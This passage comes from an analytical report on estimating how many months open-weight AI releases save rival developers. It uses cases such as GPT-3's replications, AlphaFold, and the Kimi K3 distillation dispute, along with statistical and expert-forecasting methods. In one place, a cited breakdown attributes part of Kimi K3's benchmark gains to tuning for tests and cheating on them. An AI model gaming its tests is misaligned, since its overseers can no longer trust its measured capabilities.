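These percentages don't measure shares of the time. If Cursor's 85% took two months, the same machines could do the other 15% in about 11 days. But eWeek reports that Composer 2 involved Cursor's first continued pretraining run. To build its own base, Cursor would also have had to collect the data and learn to pretrain a large model from scratch, which could have taken many months. It could probably have started from a different open model instead. The release of Kimi K2.5 would then have saved only the extra time Cursor would have needed to bring a weaker base up to the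 same level.

Harvey, a legal software company, trained its Tenet model starting from Kimi K3. IT之家's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026) reports that this took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips. At a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than eight months to repeat the training of Kimi K2, Moonshot's earlier and probably smaller model. Harvey could have finished sooner by renting more chips, so the eight months is a rough measure of the computation required, not an estimate of T(without).

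Harvey announced Tenet on 20 August 2026, 24 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, but the work on Tenet took two months. Either Harvey had the weights early, or it did part of that work on another model. An analyst who dated Harvey's access from the public release would get the absorption time wrong.

Thinking Machines Lab borrowed less. *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (吴, 2026) reports that the lab's Inkling model largely follows DeepSeek-V3's design. The lab trained its own base model, then used text generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models for the first round of fine-tuning. Because it had several sources for that text, losing Kimi K2.5 alone would probably have delayed the lab only slightly.

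### How traces mislead

Traces can lead an analyst to overestimate the time saved. A weight test shows that two models are related, but it gives the same result whether one descends from the other or both share an ancestor. Two developers who separately fine-tune Llama 2 will have related models, even if neither saw the other's work. Zhang and Goldstein say their method can't yet determine which of several related models came first. Release dates and the developers' own records can help establish the order, but an analyst who has neither may credit one release with time that an older one saved.

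Similar designs can wrongly suggest that a rival used the release when the labs arrived at them independently or followed the same published advice. Standard components are a subtler problem because the rival did use them. A tokenizer or training library may appear in every file of the rival's project and still have saved almost no time, if the rival could have switched to another one in a week.

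When a rival doesn't disclose that it used a release, the saving looks smaller than it was. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, list no parent model. Weight tests can identify some of the missing parents, but only if the rival publishes its own weights. For a closed model, an analyst has only the outputs, the company's statements and leaks. A count of confirmed cases will therefore miss more borrowing by closed developers than by open ones.

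Some of what a rival learns from a release leaves no trace in its architecture, code, weights or outputs. Its researchers may study how the released model fails, use it to check their own data, or drop a line of research because the release shows a better one. In the coding agent example, suppose the rival also learned, by experimenting with the released model, to build its practice tasks in four months instead of six. The saving would double from two months to four, and no test of the rival's system would detect the difference.

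## Timing reproductions and citations

Even when a rival clearly used a release, an analyst still has to estimate how long the rival would have taken without it. Leading labs often announce a result without releasing the model, so other developers have to match the result without access to it. An analyst can list such results and record when each one appeared, when another developer first matched it, and what information was public by then. The analyst can then do the same for similar results released openly. The difference between the two groups in how long rivals took to gain the capability is an estimate of the months saved.

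### The parts of a lag

The time between the leader's announcement and the rival's has three parts:

lag = decision time + project time + publication delay

Decision time ends when the rival starts its project, and project time ends when it has a finished model. Publication delay is how long the rival then waits to announce the model. T(without) should include only decision time and project time, since a rival can use its model before announcing it.

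Any time the leader waited before announcing doesn't change the months saved, because nobody can download weights before they are out.

### GPT-3 and its followers

OpenAI described its GPT-3 language model in a paper in May 2020 and later offered access through its own servers, but it kept the weights private. In 2022, Rethink Priorities published Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that traces how other developers caught up.

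DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It published Gopher a year later, so publication dates alone would give a lag of 19 months. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner than it did. Decision time was negative in this case because DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after October 2019, before the GPT-3 paper came out. GPT-3 then gave that effort an extra push.

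Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It was the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, and the first equally good model whose weights outside researchers could get, though Meta had to approve each request. The project took 78 days from start to finished model. The other 20 months or so were decision time and publication delay.

Meta could not have run the same 78-day project as cheaply in 2020. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a difference due mainly to Meta's newer chips. Labs with less money spent part of the decision time waiting for prices to fall. Google could afford such a model from the start, and Cottier thinks it was slow to build one because it didn't yet see how useful the model would be.

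The time a rival takes to decide it wants a model can affect both dates in the estimate. Suppose OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights with the paper and Meta needed two months to start using them. The release would have saved Meta up to 21 months. But if Meta had taken no interest in such a model for the first year, it would have started using the weights after 14 months, and the release would have saved it at most nine months.

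The lag also depends on what counts as a match. Cottier counted a model as equally good if its benchmark scores were within 2% of GPT-3's, and OPT-175B barely qualified. With a 1% limit, the first match with obtainable weights would probably have been GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, after 26 months. Cottier was 90% confident that in November 2022, after more than 29 months, there was still no model that was clearly better than GPT-3 and had weights anyone could download without approval.

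GPT-3's history comes closest to showing T(without) for a release of weights alone, because OpenAI had published the model's design and training settings. Cottier also estimated what some of the other missing or published parts were worth:

| What was public or missing | Project | Effect on project time | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings were public | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | 1 month saved | 0–3 months |
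| No suitable open training code | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months lost | 1–6 months |
| No suitable open training code | Meta's OPT | 2 weeks lost | 1–6 weeks |
| No large enough open dataset, or code to build one | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks lost | 1–10 weeks |

These are one researcher's judgements, informed by interviews, but the gap between Meta and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, is plausible because a lab with more engineers can write missing code faster. The same published code would therefore save a strong rival less time than a weak one.

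### AlphaFold 2 and o1

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at the CASP14 conference in late 2020. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues described a similar system, RoseTTAFold, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021). They knew of five features of DeepMind's design from the conference but had no published method to follow.

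The RoseTTAFold paper came out on 15 July 2021, seven months after the CASP14 conference. A public testing service had been evaluating the system since 15 May, so it was working after about five months. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, scoring 80.3% against 90.2% on one measure of structural accuracy, according to Epoch AI's reading of a chart. It would fail Cottier's 2% test, so five months is how long it took to produce a weaker substitute. Its developers had also built the next-best method at CASP14, and most groups would have needed longer.

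Public dates may reveal little about project time, as with OpenAI's o1. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 are an upper limit on DeepSeek's decision time and project time combined. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had the method working about two weeks after the o1 announcement. If the rumour is true, using Anthropic's launch date would make the estimate of its T(without) too late.

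### Comparing open results with closed ones

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 seem well suited to a comparison of open and closed releases. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and weights, but when it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it provided only a web server. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use on 11 November 2024, with the weights available on request, according to Goddard's (2024) post to a protein-modelling mailing list, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*.

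Other developers rebuilt much of AlphaFold 3 within months. HelixFold3 appeared in August 2024, three months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, and Boltz, which companies could use freely, followed in November. Reproducing the open AlphaFold 2 took longer. *HelixFold* (2022), published a year after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 paper, reported a version that developers could train from scratch, with accuracy on par with the original. It lists OpenFold and Uni-Fold as earlier efforts.

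AlphaFold 2 probably took longer to reproduce than AlphaFold 3 because few people needed to rebuild a model they could already run. The developers who rebuilt AlphaFold 3 also had three years of experience with the earlier code. The difference in reproduction times therefore doesn't show that releasing code slows rivals down. For an open result, the relevant date is when rivals could first use it, whether or not anyone reproduced it. On that basis, fully releasing AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 would have saved a company up to six months, if Boltz was an adequate substitute.

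Some reproductions also depend on the release they reproduce. In *OpenProteinSet* (2023), OpenFold scored 73.8 on a set of 90 protein targets and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. But training OpenFold entirely from scratch was too expensive, so its developers used AlphaFold 2's weights to generate part of the training data. OpenFold's timing therefore doesn't measure how long the reproduction would have taken without those weights.

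### Timing a rival's first citation

Reproductions are rare, and a rival usually writes many more papers than it reproduces models. A citation lag is the time from a release to the first paper in which the rival cites it or builds on it. Measuring one takes four steps:

1. Find the rival's papers from the authors' affiliations.
2. Date each paper by its first public version, which may be a preprint that came out long before the journal article.
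3. Separate papers that use the released model from papers that only mention it.
4. Follow every release for the same length of time.

Most citations fail step 3. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) collected 108,514 papers citing 62 language models and classified 22,504 of them, about a fifth, as using the cited model to produce a result.

Trišović sorted the citing sentences with an AI classifier that mistook 6% of background mentions for use and found 58% of the real uses. The study examined the shape of an adoption curve, for which these errors matter less than they would for dating the first adoption. If errors are independent, 20 background mentions have a 71% chance of producing at least one false "use", which could make the estimated date too early. Missing the real first use would make it too late. Reading a rival's earliest citing papers by hand is safer.

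Step 4 is needed because older releases have had more time to collect citations. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) counts citations within 12, 18 and 24 months of each paper's publication. Its data end on 6 March 2026, so the 24-month count leaves out every paper published after 6 March 2024.

The most direct timing evidence for Chinese and American developers comes from *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), which counts forks, or personal copies, of the code repositories for models including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Developers in both countries forked the repositories at similar rates just after release, and forking continued for longer in China. This suggests that access itself caused little delay for Chinese developers.

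The country labels are rough, however, because Jin and colleagues assigned each fork to a country by the hour of day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese. GitHub's public records use UTC, so the "Chinese" hours include the European working day and the New York morning. A fork also shows only that someone copied the files, so its date doesn't mark the end of the absorption time.

The same study searched papers by researchers at 35 American and 11 Chinese company groups for the names of models. Companies in both countries mentioned both American and Chinese models, with a modest preference for domestic ones. But US patents hardly ever mentioned Chinese models. Lawyers review patents before filing, and companies may prefer not to name a Chinese model in them. An analyst who searched only patents could date an American company's first use of a Chinese model far too late, or miss it altogether.

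Broader studies of citations and publications link AI research in the US and China, but they don't show when any particular release had an effect. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that Chinese AI patents have stronger citation links to American AI patents than other Chinese patents do. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) finds that the past US share of AI publications helps predict China's later share. Chinese researchers may have followed American work, or both countries may have responded to the same developments, with the US responding first.

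A citation also doesn't show that the rival needed the release. Researchers cite models they only compare against, and they may stop citing a tool once everyone uses it. A company that publishes nothing leaves no citations. Like other traces of use, the first paper to cite a release can't be used to date T(without).

### Imitation times in older industries

Economists timed imitation decades before large language models existed. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a 1981 study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. The study measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's applied research to the launch of its product, so it excludes the time the imitator spent deciding whether to imitate.

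Mansfield found that imitators took 70% as long as the innovator on average, and between 40% and 100% as long for about half the products. OPT-175B is within that range, since its 78 days were 85% of the 92 days that Cottier estimates for GPT-3. Its cost does not fit Mansfield's findings, because imitation cost 65% as much as innovation on average, while newer chips helped Meta spend only about an eighth as much on computing as OpenAI.

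An analyst who knows little about the rival can use the ratio as a rough starting point. Suppose the leader's project took ten months and the rival would have started three months after the announcement. With the average ratio, T(without) would be ten months after the announcement. With ratios of 40% and 100%, it would be seven and 13 months after.

Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly information reaches rivals. Rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed workings of a new product within about a year. These figures probably overstate the delay for AI results published with a technical paper, and are more relevant when a lab announces a model without explaining it.

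Of the 48 products, 14 had no imitator yet. For those, Mansfield's team used the innovators' estimates of how long imitation would take. An innovator may overestimate how hard its product is to copy, but excluding those products could have removed the hardest ones to copy from the sample.

### Reproductions that haven't happened yet

Suppose an analyst lists six closed results. Rivals matched three of them after 4, 6 and 12 months. The other three are still unmatched after 8, 18 and 24 months.

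Rivals have matched three of the six results, after an average of 7.3 months. That average is too low because it leaves out the three results that no rival has matched. Counting those three as if rivals had matched them today raises the average to 12 months, which is still too low because those waits aren't over.

The Kaplan–Meier method, from medical statistics, counts each unfinished case for as long as the analyst has observed it. Whenever a rival matches a result, the analyst multiplies the share still unmatched by the fraction of observed cases that remain:

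| Month | Cases unmatched and still observed | Matched this month | Share still unmatched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |

Only three cases remain in month 12, because the eight-month-old result has not been observed for that long. The estimated share of cases not yet completed falls below half in that month, so the estimated median is 12 months. The median of the completed cases alone is six months.

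The average wait is harder to estimate. The area under this curve over the first 24 months gives an average of 15 months, but that counts any longer wait as 24 months, so the full average must be longer. If matches occur at a constant rate, as Commey's model assumes, three matches in 72 months of combined waiting imply an average wait of 24 months.

These differences change the estimate of months saved. If rivals took a median of five months to start using comparable open releases, the estimated saving is seven months using the Kaplan–Meier median but one month using only the completed cases.

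The method assumes that results not yet matched are otherwise like the rest, which is wrong if newer results are harder to match. Attempts can also stop before they succeed. Cottier knew of only two projects that clearly set out to replicate GPT-3, Meta's and EleutherAI's. EleutherAI produced a smaller, weaker model in February 2022 and had not matched GPT-3 when Cottier was writing. The 23-month figure therefore covers only Meta's project, which succeeded.

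A downloadable equivalent may appear while a rival is still working on its own model. If the estimate is of the time the rival needs to build that model, the case counts as unfinished at that date. If it is of the time until the rival has any adequate substitute, the download counts as the match.

Citation studies can have the same problem. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) measures how many days AI papers take to reach 25 citations, and finds that the number has fallen. It counts only papers that reached 25, and a recent paper can have done so only if it was cited quickly, so this selection could explain part of the fall. Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising, and found that each year's models reached peak scientific use 27% sooner than the previous year's. The trend held when Trišović varied the minimum age for including a model, which makes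 it less likely that the exclusion caused it.

### Missing attempts, hard results and simultaneous discovery

Even a complete list of published results leaves out unannounced attempts, which causes two errors that won't necessarily cancel. Labs rarely publicise failures, which makes reproduction look easier than it is. They may also keep successes quiet, as Anthropic would have done if the o1 rumour is right, which makes reproduction look slower than it is.

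Developers also choose which results to release. If they hold back the hardest ones, rivals will take longer to match closed results partly because those results are harder. In the six-result example, suppose rivals would have needed only nine months to match the open results if those had been closed. The true saving would then be four months instead of seven.

Secrecy may also be more common where it works best. For two of the unpatented products in Mansfield's sample, a patent would have made imitation faster and cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret. Savings calculated from such well-kept secrets would be too large for a result that rivals could easily work out themselves.

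Simultaneous discovery can look like copying in later accounts. RoseTTAFold was already running in May 2021, and DeepMind didn't publish AlphaFold 2's method until July, so RoseTTAFold's developers can't have modified code that DeepMind had not released. *Exploring the World of Membrane Proteins*, a review article, nevertheless says that RoseTTAFold modified AlphaFold 2's code. The work was not fully independent, because RoseTTAFold's developers did learn from DeepMind's conference presentation.

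The best check is the date the rival started. DeepMind was already scaling up its own language models when GPT-3 appeared, and Cottier guesses that some other lab would have reached the same result within about six months without the paper. Gopher's seven months are therefore a reasonable guide for a rival that already has a similar project under way. OPT-175B is the better precedent for a rival that has not started, and its 78 days of work are added to a separate estimate of when that rival would have begun.

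## Asking experts and forecasters

Past reproduction times are useful only if someone can judge how well they fit the rival in question. An analyst can ask for that judgement from experts who know the labs or from forecasters with good records on other questions. These people can consider things that leave no public record, such as how badly a lab wants a model. But they often answer a slightly different question from the one the analyst meant, and nobody can check their answers about T(without), the time the rival would have taken without the release.

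### How much GPT-3 sped up other labs

Besides timing the reproductions of GPT-3, Cottier made one of the few published estimates of how many months a model saved rival labs. The first step was to work out how much earlier GPT-3 appeared, in May 2020, than experts would have expected. Cottier averaged three estimates:

| Basis | Expected date | Months early | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
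| The same trend, adjusted for unusually expensive models | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A remark by a researcher who had trained large language models | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The trend line reaches GPT-3's training compute, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, in June 2022. But it describes average models, and expensive ones often used ten times as much. For the second estimate, Cottier therefore took the date when the line reaches a tenth of GPT-3's compute. The weighted average is

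0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months.

Cottier rounded this to 11 months, with a 90% interval of five to 17, and warned that the interval was probably too narrow because it ignored correlations between the inputs. Each input has a margin of about ten months either way. Weighting reduces these margins to three, five and two months. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined margin is √(3² + 5² + 2²) = 6.2 months, which reproduces Cottier's interval. If they all go in the same direction, the margin is ten months and the interval is one to 21 months. The first two inputs use the same data and the same trend, so the right margin is between these two values.

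The three estimates also disagree, and two of them (2 and 25 months) fall outside the interval calculated from their average. An analyst could instead treat each weight as the probability that its estimate is correct. With bell-shaped errors, the 90% interval would then run from six months late to 31 months early.

The 11 months measure how surprising GPT-3 was. Cottier then estimated how much it sped up other labs. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling up language models by six months, with a 90% interval from one month to 18. Cottier based this guess on how surprising GPT-3 was, how much publicity it got, and what people at the labs said, without a formula for converting the 11 months into six. One of those people, a DeepMind researcher, described GPT-3 as an extra push for work already under way.

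The researcher in the table said that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. That answers the second step's question, but Cottier used it in the first step. If it also influenced the six-month guess, Cottier counted it twice.

DeepMind finished its Gopher model in December 2020. If the whole speed-up applied to Gopher, DeepMind would have finished it in June 2021 without GPT-3, with an interval from January 2021 to June 2022.

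OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, so none of this is an estimate of how much time open weights save. Other labs had a paper, a hosted service and news of the model. Cottier could not separate the effects of inside knowledge, the paper and the publicity. Most of the publicity came after users began posting about what the hosted model could do. A developer that announces and hosts a model can speed up rivals in this way without publishing the weights.

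### OpenAI's forecasters

OpenAI put similar questions to forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions before it launched GPT-4, another model whose weights it kept private. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI asked them to predict how changing the launch date, the publicity or the way it sold access would affect concrete indicators of "acceleration risk". This is OpenAI's term for the danger that a race between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner.

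The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model more quietly than GPT-3 would both reduce acceleration. OpenAI added that recent launches had shown the limits of staying quiet, especially when a model has new abilities that people can easily try. OpenAI tried to avoid hype in its GPT-3 paper, for example, but users created it anyway.

The report leaves out the number of forecasters, the wording of the questions, the indicators and all the predicted values. "Reduce acceleration" could mean by a week or by a year, and readers can't tell whether the forecasters agreed. Several of the harms in OpenAI's definition, such as weaker safety standards, aren't naturally measured in months.

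The design was better than the reporting. Asking about specific alternatives, such as a launch six months later, gives forecasters a definite counterfactual. A developer could use the same approach to compare releasing open weights now, releasing them later, and offering only hosted access.

In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by raising demand for competing products there. That demand would shorten the time a rival takes to decide to build a model, and compute projections don't include that time. OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental.

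### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and commentators immediately began arguing about how far behind it was and how much it owed to distillation of Anthropic's Claude models. They seemed to disagree widely, partly because they were answering different questions:

| Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Lambert | How far behind is Kimi K3? | 3–5 months |
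| Zvi Mowshowitz | How far behind is Kimi K3? | At least 4 months, median guess 6 |
| Nathan Lambert | How much did distillation contribute to it? | A relatively small amount at most |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | How much did distillation contribute to it? | Clearly some, nothing close to all |
| Gavin Leech | What share of its outsized benchmark gains came from distilling Claude? | 15% |
| Beren | Would Chinese labs slow down much without access to US models? | No |

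Lambert, who has helped build open models in the US, gave these answers in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also reproduced the breakdown by Leech, an independent AI researcher, in *On Kimi K3*. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, wrote about Chinese labs in general, a month before Kimi K3 came out.

The two gap estimates overlap between four and five months. Much of the remaining difference is about what to measure. Lambert relied largely on rankings from public tests, while Mowshowitz expected Kimi K3 to do worse in practical work than on benchmarks and adjusted for that. The answers on distillation are also compatible, since a 15% contribution is small but clearly more than nothing.

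Leech's figure is a share of test-score gains, and only of the "outsized" ones, so it can't be read as a share of the months saved. Leech attributed another 65% of those gains to tuning for benchmarks, concentrating on common uses, shallow generalisation and cheating on tests. Leech split the remaining 20% equally between innovations and real improvement on unfamiliar tasks.

To convert the 15% into time, an analyst has to decide what it is 15% of. On scaling01's trend lines, Kimi K3 is 2.9 months behind on one index and 6.1 months behind on ECI. If the outsized gain is the 3.2-month difference between the two, distillation accounts for about two weeks. Applying the 15% to a year of Moonshot's progress instead gives almost two months. There may be no outsized gain on ECI, because Mowshowitz notes that Kimi K3's preliminary score is exactly on the Chinese trend line. That trend already includes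 whatever Chinese labs gained from earlier distillation.

The breakdown also doesn't account for substitutes. Only three of Leech's 15 percentage points are for imitating Claude's outputs. The other 12 are for using frontier models to grade Moonshot's own synthetic data or to pick the best of several outputs. If another available model could have done that grading and picking nearly as well, losing Claude would have delayed Moonshot only slightly.

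Beren comes closest to asking about T(without). Beren argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come later, when the model is trained on its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek showed that a lab can skip the distilled data, though the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. Labs could also pay experts in China to write examples, which Beren describes as slow and expensive. These alternatives suggest that a lab without distilled data would face a modest delay, but Beren doesn't estimate how long.

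In an earlier article, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert doubted that the effect of distillation would be easy to measure as a time gap. Lambert notes that data from a particular teacher sometimes makes the student worse, so the number of outputs a lab collected is a poor guide to what it gained.

Observers also disagree about the facts. Fortune (2026) described Kimi K3 as a Mythos-level model that had arrived months ahead of schedule. Mowshowitz thought it was still solidly behind Claude Mythos Preview and roughly on trend. Kimi K3's timing might need a special explanation only if it arrived early.

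Another disagreement is over what Moonshot did. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for such claims (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

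After a White House official accused Kimi of copying Anthropic, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The blogger ignacyr says Moonshot's defence cited a gap of 37 days, which would put Fable's launch on 9 June. Anthropic had switched Fable off for a time in June, so 1 July may be the date it came back.

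Neither count settles the matter. Moonshot could hardly have trained such a large model entirely on Fable's outputs in 37 days, but it might have used them in the last stage of training. It could also have used older Claude models for much longer, so the dates limit only how much Fable contributed, not how much Claude models contributed overall.

*America First*, a newsletter article on whether the US could slow AI progress alone, uses Leech's breakdown while doubting how confident Leech would be in it. The article calls for a measure of how much of each foreign release is "downstream" of US models, but that measure would still need converting into months. It would be more useful to ask when Moonshot would have had a model as good as Kimi K3 if Anthropic had blocked all of Moonshot's access to Claude from January 2026. Two people who agree on the 15% could give very different dates.

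### How much time spies saved the Soviet Union

Experts have had much longer to study how espionage sped up the Soviet atomic bomb programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, after years of spying on the British and American projects. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. By that estimate, T(without), the date the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without spying, is no earlier than February 1951.

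Later historians estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account on the website of the company MiGFlug. That puts T(without) between August 1950 and August 1951. The committee's estimate of 18 months is in the middle of the historians' range, but it was a minimum.

An estimate based on forecasts from the time would have been far too large. Weeks before the test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Using that date as T(without) would give a saving of almost four years, nearly twice the top of the historians' range. A forecaster who underestimates a rival's own ability will overestimate the value of outside help.

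The committee's reasoning also shows how hard it is to divide credit among sources. Time's *SPIES* reports that the committee considered Klaus Fuchs the most important source of scientific knowledge and that David Greenglass supplied mechanical details. The committee also suggested that Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950, had told the Soviets how to make plutonium. Pontecorvo left a year after the test, so he could have contributed to it only if he had passed on secrets before he left.

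Fuchs gave the Soviets key information on implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of the historian David Holloway's work. But MiGFlug notes that another Los Alamos spy, Theodore Hall, also passed on the implosion secret. Losing Fuchs alone might therefore have delayed the Soviets much less than losing both men.

The Soviets also needed more than information. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books describes how they followed the Manhattan Project's route but still had to get uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and search for deposits at home. If uranium was the bottleneck, knowing the bomb's design earlier would have saved little or no time. In this respect, the spies' reports were more like a detailed technical paper than a set of model weights, which a rival can start using as soon as it has the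 hardware.

### Asking a better question

An expert can give a useful answer only if the question fixes both histories. For a planned release, the analyst could ask:

1. If the developer publishes the weights on 1 March, when will the rival first have internal use of a model that scores at least 80% on a named test?
2. If the developer offers the model only as a hosted service, when will the rival first have internal use of a model that reaches that score?

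In both questions, the analyst should tell the experts to assume that other developers release their models as they otherwise would. The analyst should also say who will decide when the rival reached the score, and which records they will use.

For each question, the expert should give an early, middle and late date, for instance the dates by which the rival has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of having built a comparable model. The expert should also give the chance that the rival doesn't build one within, say, three years. Otherwise, an expert who thinks the rival may never build one has to invent a date.

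Asking for both dates separately exposes mistakes that a single question, "how many months will this save?", would hide. An expert may say "six months" while thinking of the current capability gap, without considering how long the rival will take to absorb the model. But an analyst can't get the range of savings by subtracting one set of dates from the other, since the same events can delay both. Consider an expert who thinks that loose and strict chip controls are equally likely:

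| Chip controls | Months until use with the release | Months until use without it | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Strict | 5 | 17 | 12 |

Suppose an expert considers two scenarios, one in which the release saves the rival four months and one in which it saves 12. Subtracting the rival's latest date with the release from its earliest date without it gives a saving of two months, and subtracting the earliest date with it from the latest date without it gives 14. Neither saving can happen, because each calculation mixes dates from different scenarios. The average is eight months either way, but asking the expert for both dates within each scenario avoids the false extremes.

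Calibration questions test how accurate the experts are and whether their ranges are wide enough. They should resemble the real question, such as how long after a model's release a given lab will publish a product built on it. An analyst can score a 90% range by adding its width to 20 times the distance between the range and the correct answer, if the answer falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If one expert says two to six months, another says one to 12, and the answer turns out to be seven, the first scores 4 + 20 = 24 and the second scores 11. If the answer had been five months, the first would have scored 4 and the second 11.

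The analyst can then give more weight to experts who score well. Cottier weighted each method by judgement, which is reasonable when there are no past answers to score. Equal weights would have given 13 months instead of 11, so the choice of weights mattered less than the disagreement between the inputs.

Weights based on experts' accuracy on a few questions are unreliable. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer 90% of the time has a 26% chance of missing two or more. An overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of missing at most one. With so few questions, weights partway between equal and accuracy-based are safer.

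The experts should first answer alone and write down their reasons before discussing them. The reasons can reveal that two answers share a source. For instance, Leech's breakdown appears in both *On Kimi K3* and *America First*, and an analyst who counted it as two independent opinions would be too confident. The reasons can also show that one expert has assumed another open model will arrive in August while the rest have forgotten about it. After reading each other's reasons, the experts can revise their answers, and the analyst should keep both the original and revised answers.

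It also helps to record what each expert stands to gain. A Moonshot employee has reason to play down distillation, and a US official who wants tighter controls has reason to play it up. Either could still be right, but their accuracy on past questions is a better basis for weighting their answers than how certain they sound.

### Scoring answers about a history that didn't happen

Expert estimates of the months saved can't be checked against the outcome, because nobody can observe how long the rival would have taken without the release. Suppose two experts both predict that a rival will be using a model three months after its release. One thinks the rival would have needed six months without the release and the other thinks 18, so they estimate savings of three and 15 months. If the rival is using the model after three months, both predictions were correct, but nobody learns which expert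 was right about the saving.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 without waiting the extra six months, so nobody can check what its forecasters predicted about a delayed launch. If OpenAI published their predictions about the actual launch, those could be compared with what happened.

An analyst can still score forecasts of several things that bear on T(without). Forecasters can predict when another developer will publish an equally good open model, or how many chips the rival will have next year. The answers will become known even if the developer publishes, though the release may have changed them. Forecasters can also estimate how long rivals took to match older models whose weights stayed private, because the date without a release is known for those models. For example, they could estimate the time between GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B, which was 23 months, but this only tests people who don't already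 know the answer.

Researchers can check some answers for consistency before the outcome is known. An expert who expects a substitute to appear within two months, and thinks the rival could use it immediately, can't also expect the release to save ten months. Experts who estimate a saving for each of two interchangeable releases should be able to explain what would happen if neither model were released.

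Even accurate forecasts can give the wrong saving, because the developer's decision about whether to release may itself contain information about the rival. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong rival would need four months to build an equal model of its own, and a weak one would need 16. Either could use a released model after two months, so the release would save a strong rival two months and a weak one 14, an average of eight.

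Now suppose the developer is more willing to publish when rivals are close behind, so it publishes 80% of the time if the rival is strong but only 20% of the time if it is weak. If the developer holds back, the rival is probably weak, so a good forecaster will expect it to need 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 4 = 13.6 months. Subtracting the two months it would need after a release gives an estimated saving of 11.6 months. But when the developer publishes, the rival is probably strong, and the average saving is only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 14 = 4.4 months.

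The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the developer publishes. They then have no reason to think differently about the rival depending on whether the developer publishes, so their answers should give the eight-month average. If the developer has already revealed something about the rival, forecasters can account for it in both answers.

A developer with many models could toss a coin to decide whether to publish each model's weights or keep the model hosted. Before each toss, forecasters would predict when a rival would reach a given capability under each outcome, and only the forecast for the outcome that occurred would be scored. This wouldn't reveal how many months any single release saved, but over enough models the scores would show how well the forecasters predicted both dates. Developers are unlikely to agree to this for their most capable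 models, which are the ones governments most want to know about.

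## Finding a comparison without the release

Even without random assignment, policy or accident sometimes keeps a model from some developers and not others. An analyst can then estimate T(without) from the progress of an untreated comparison, which is a similar developer or period without the release.

### Why a public release leaves nobody untreated

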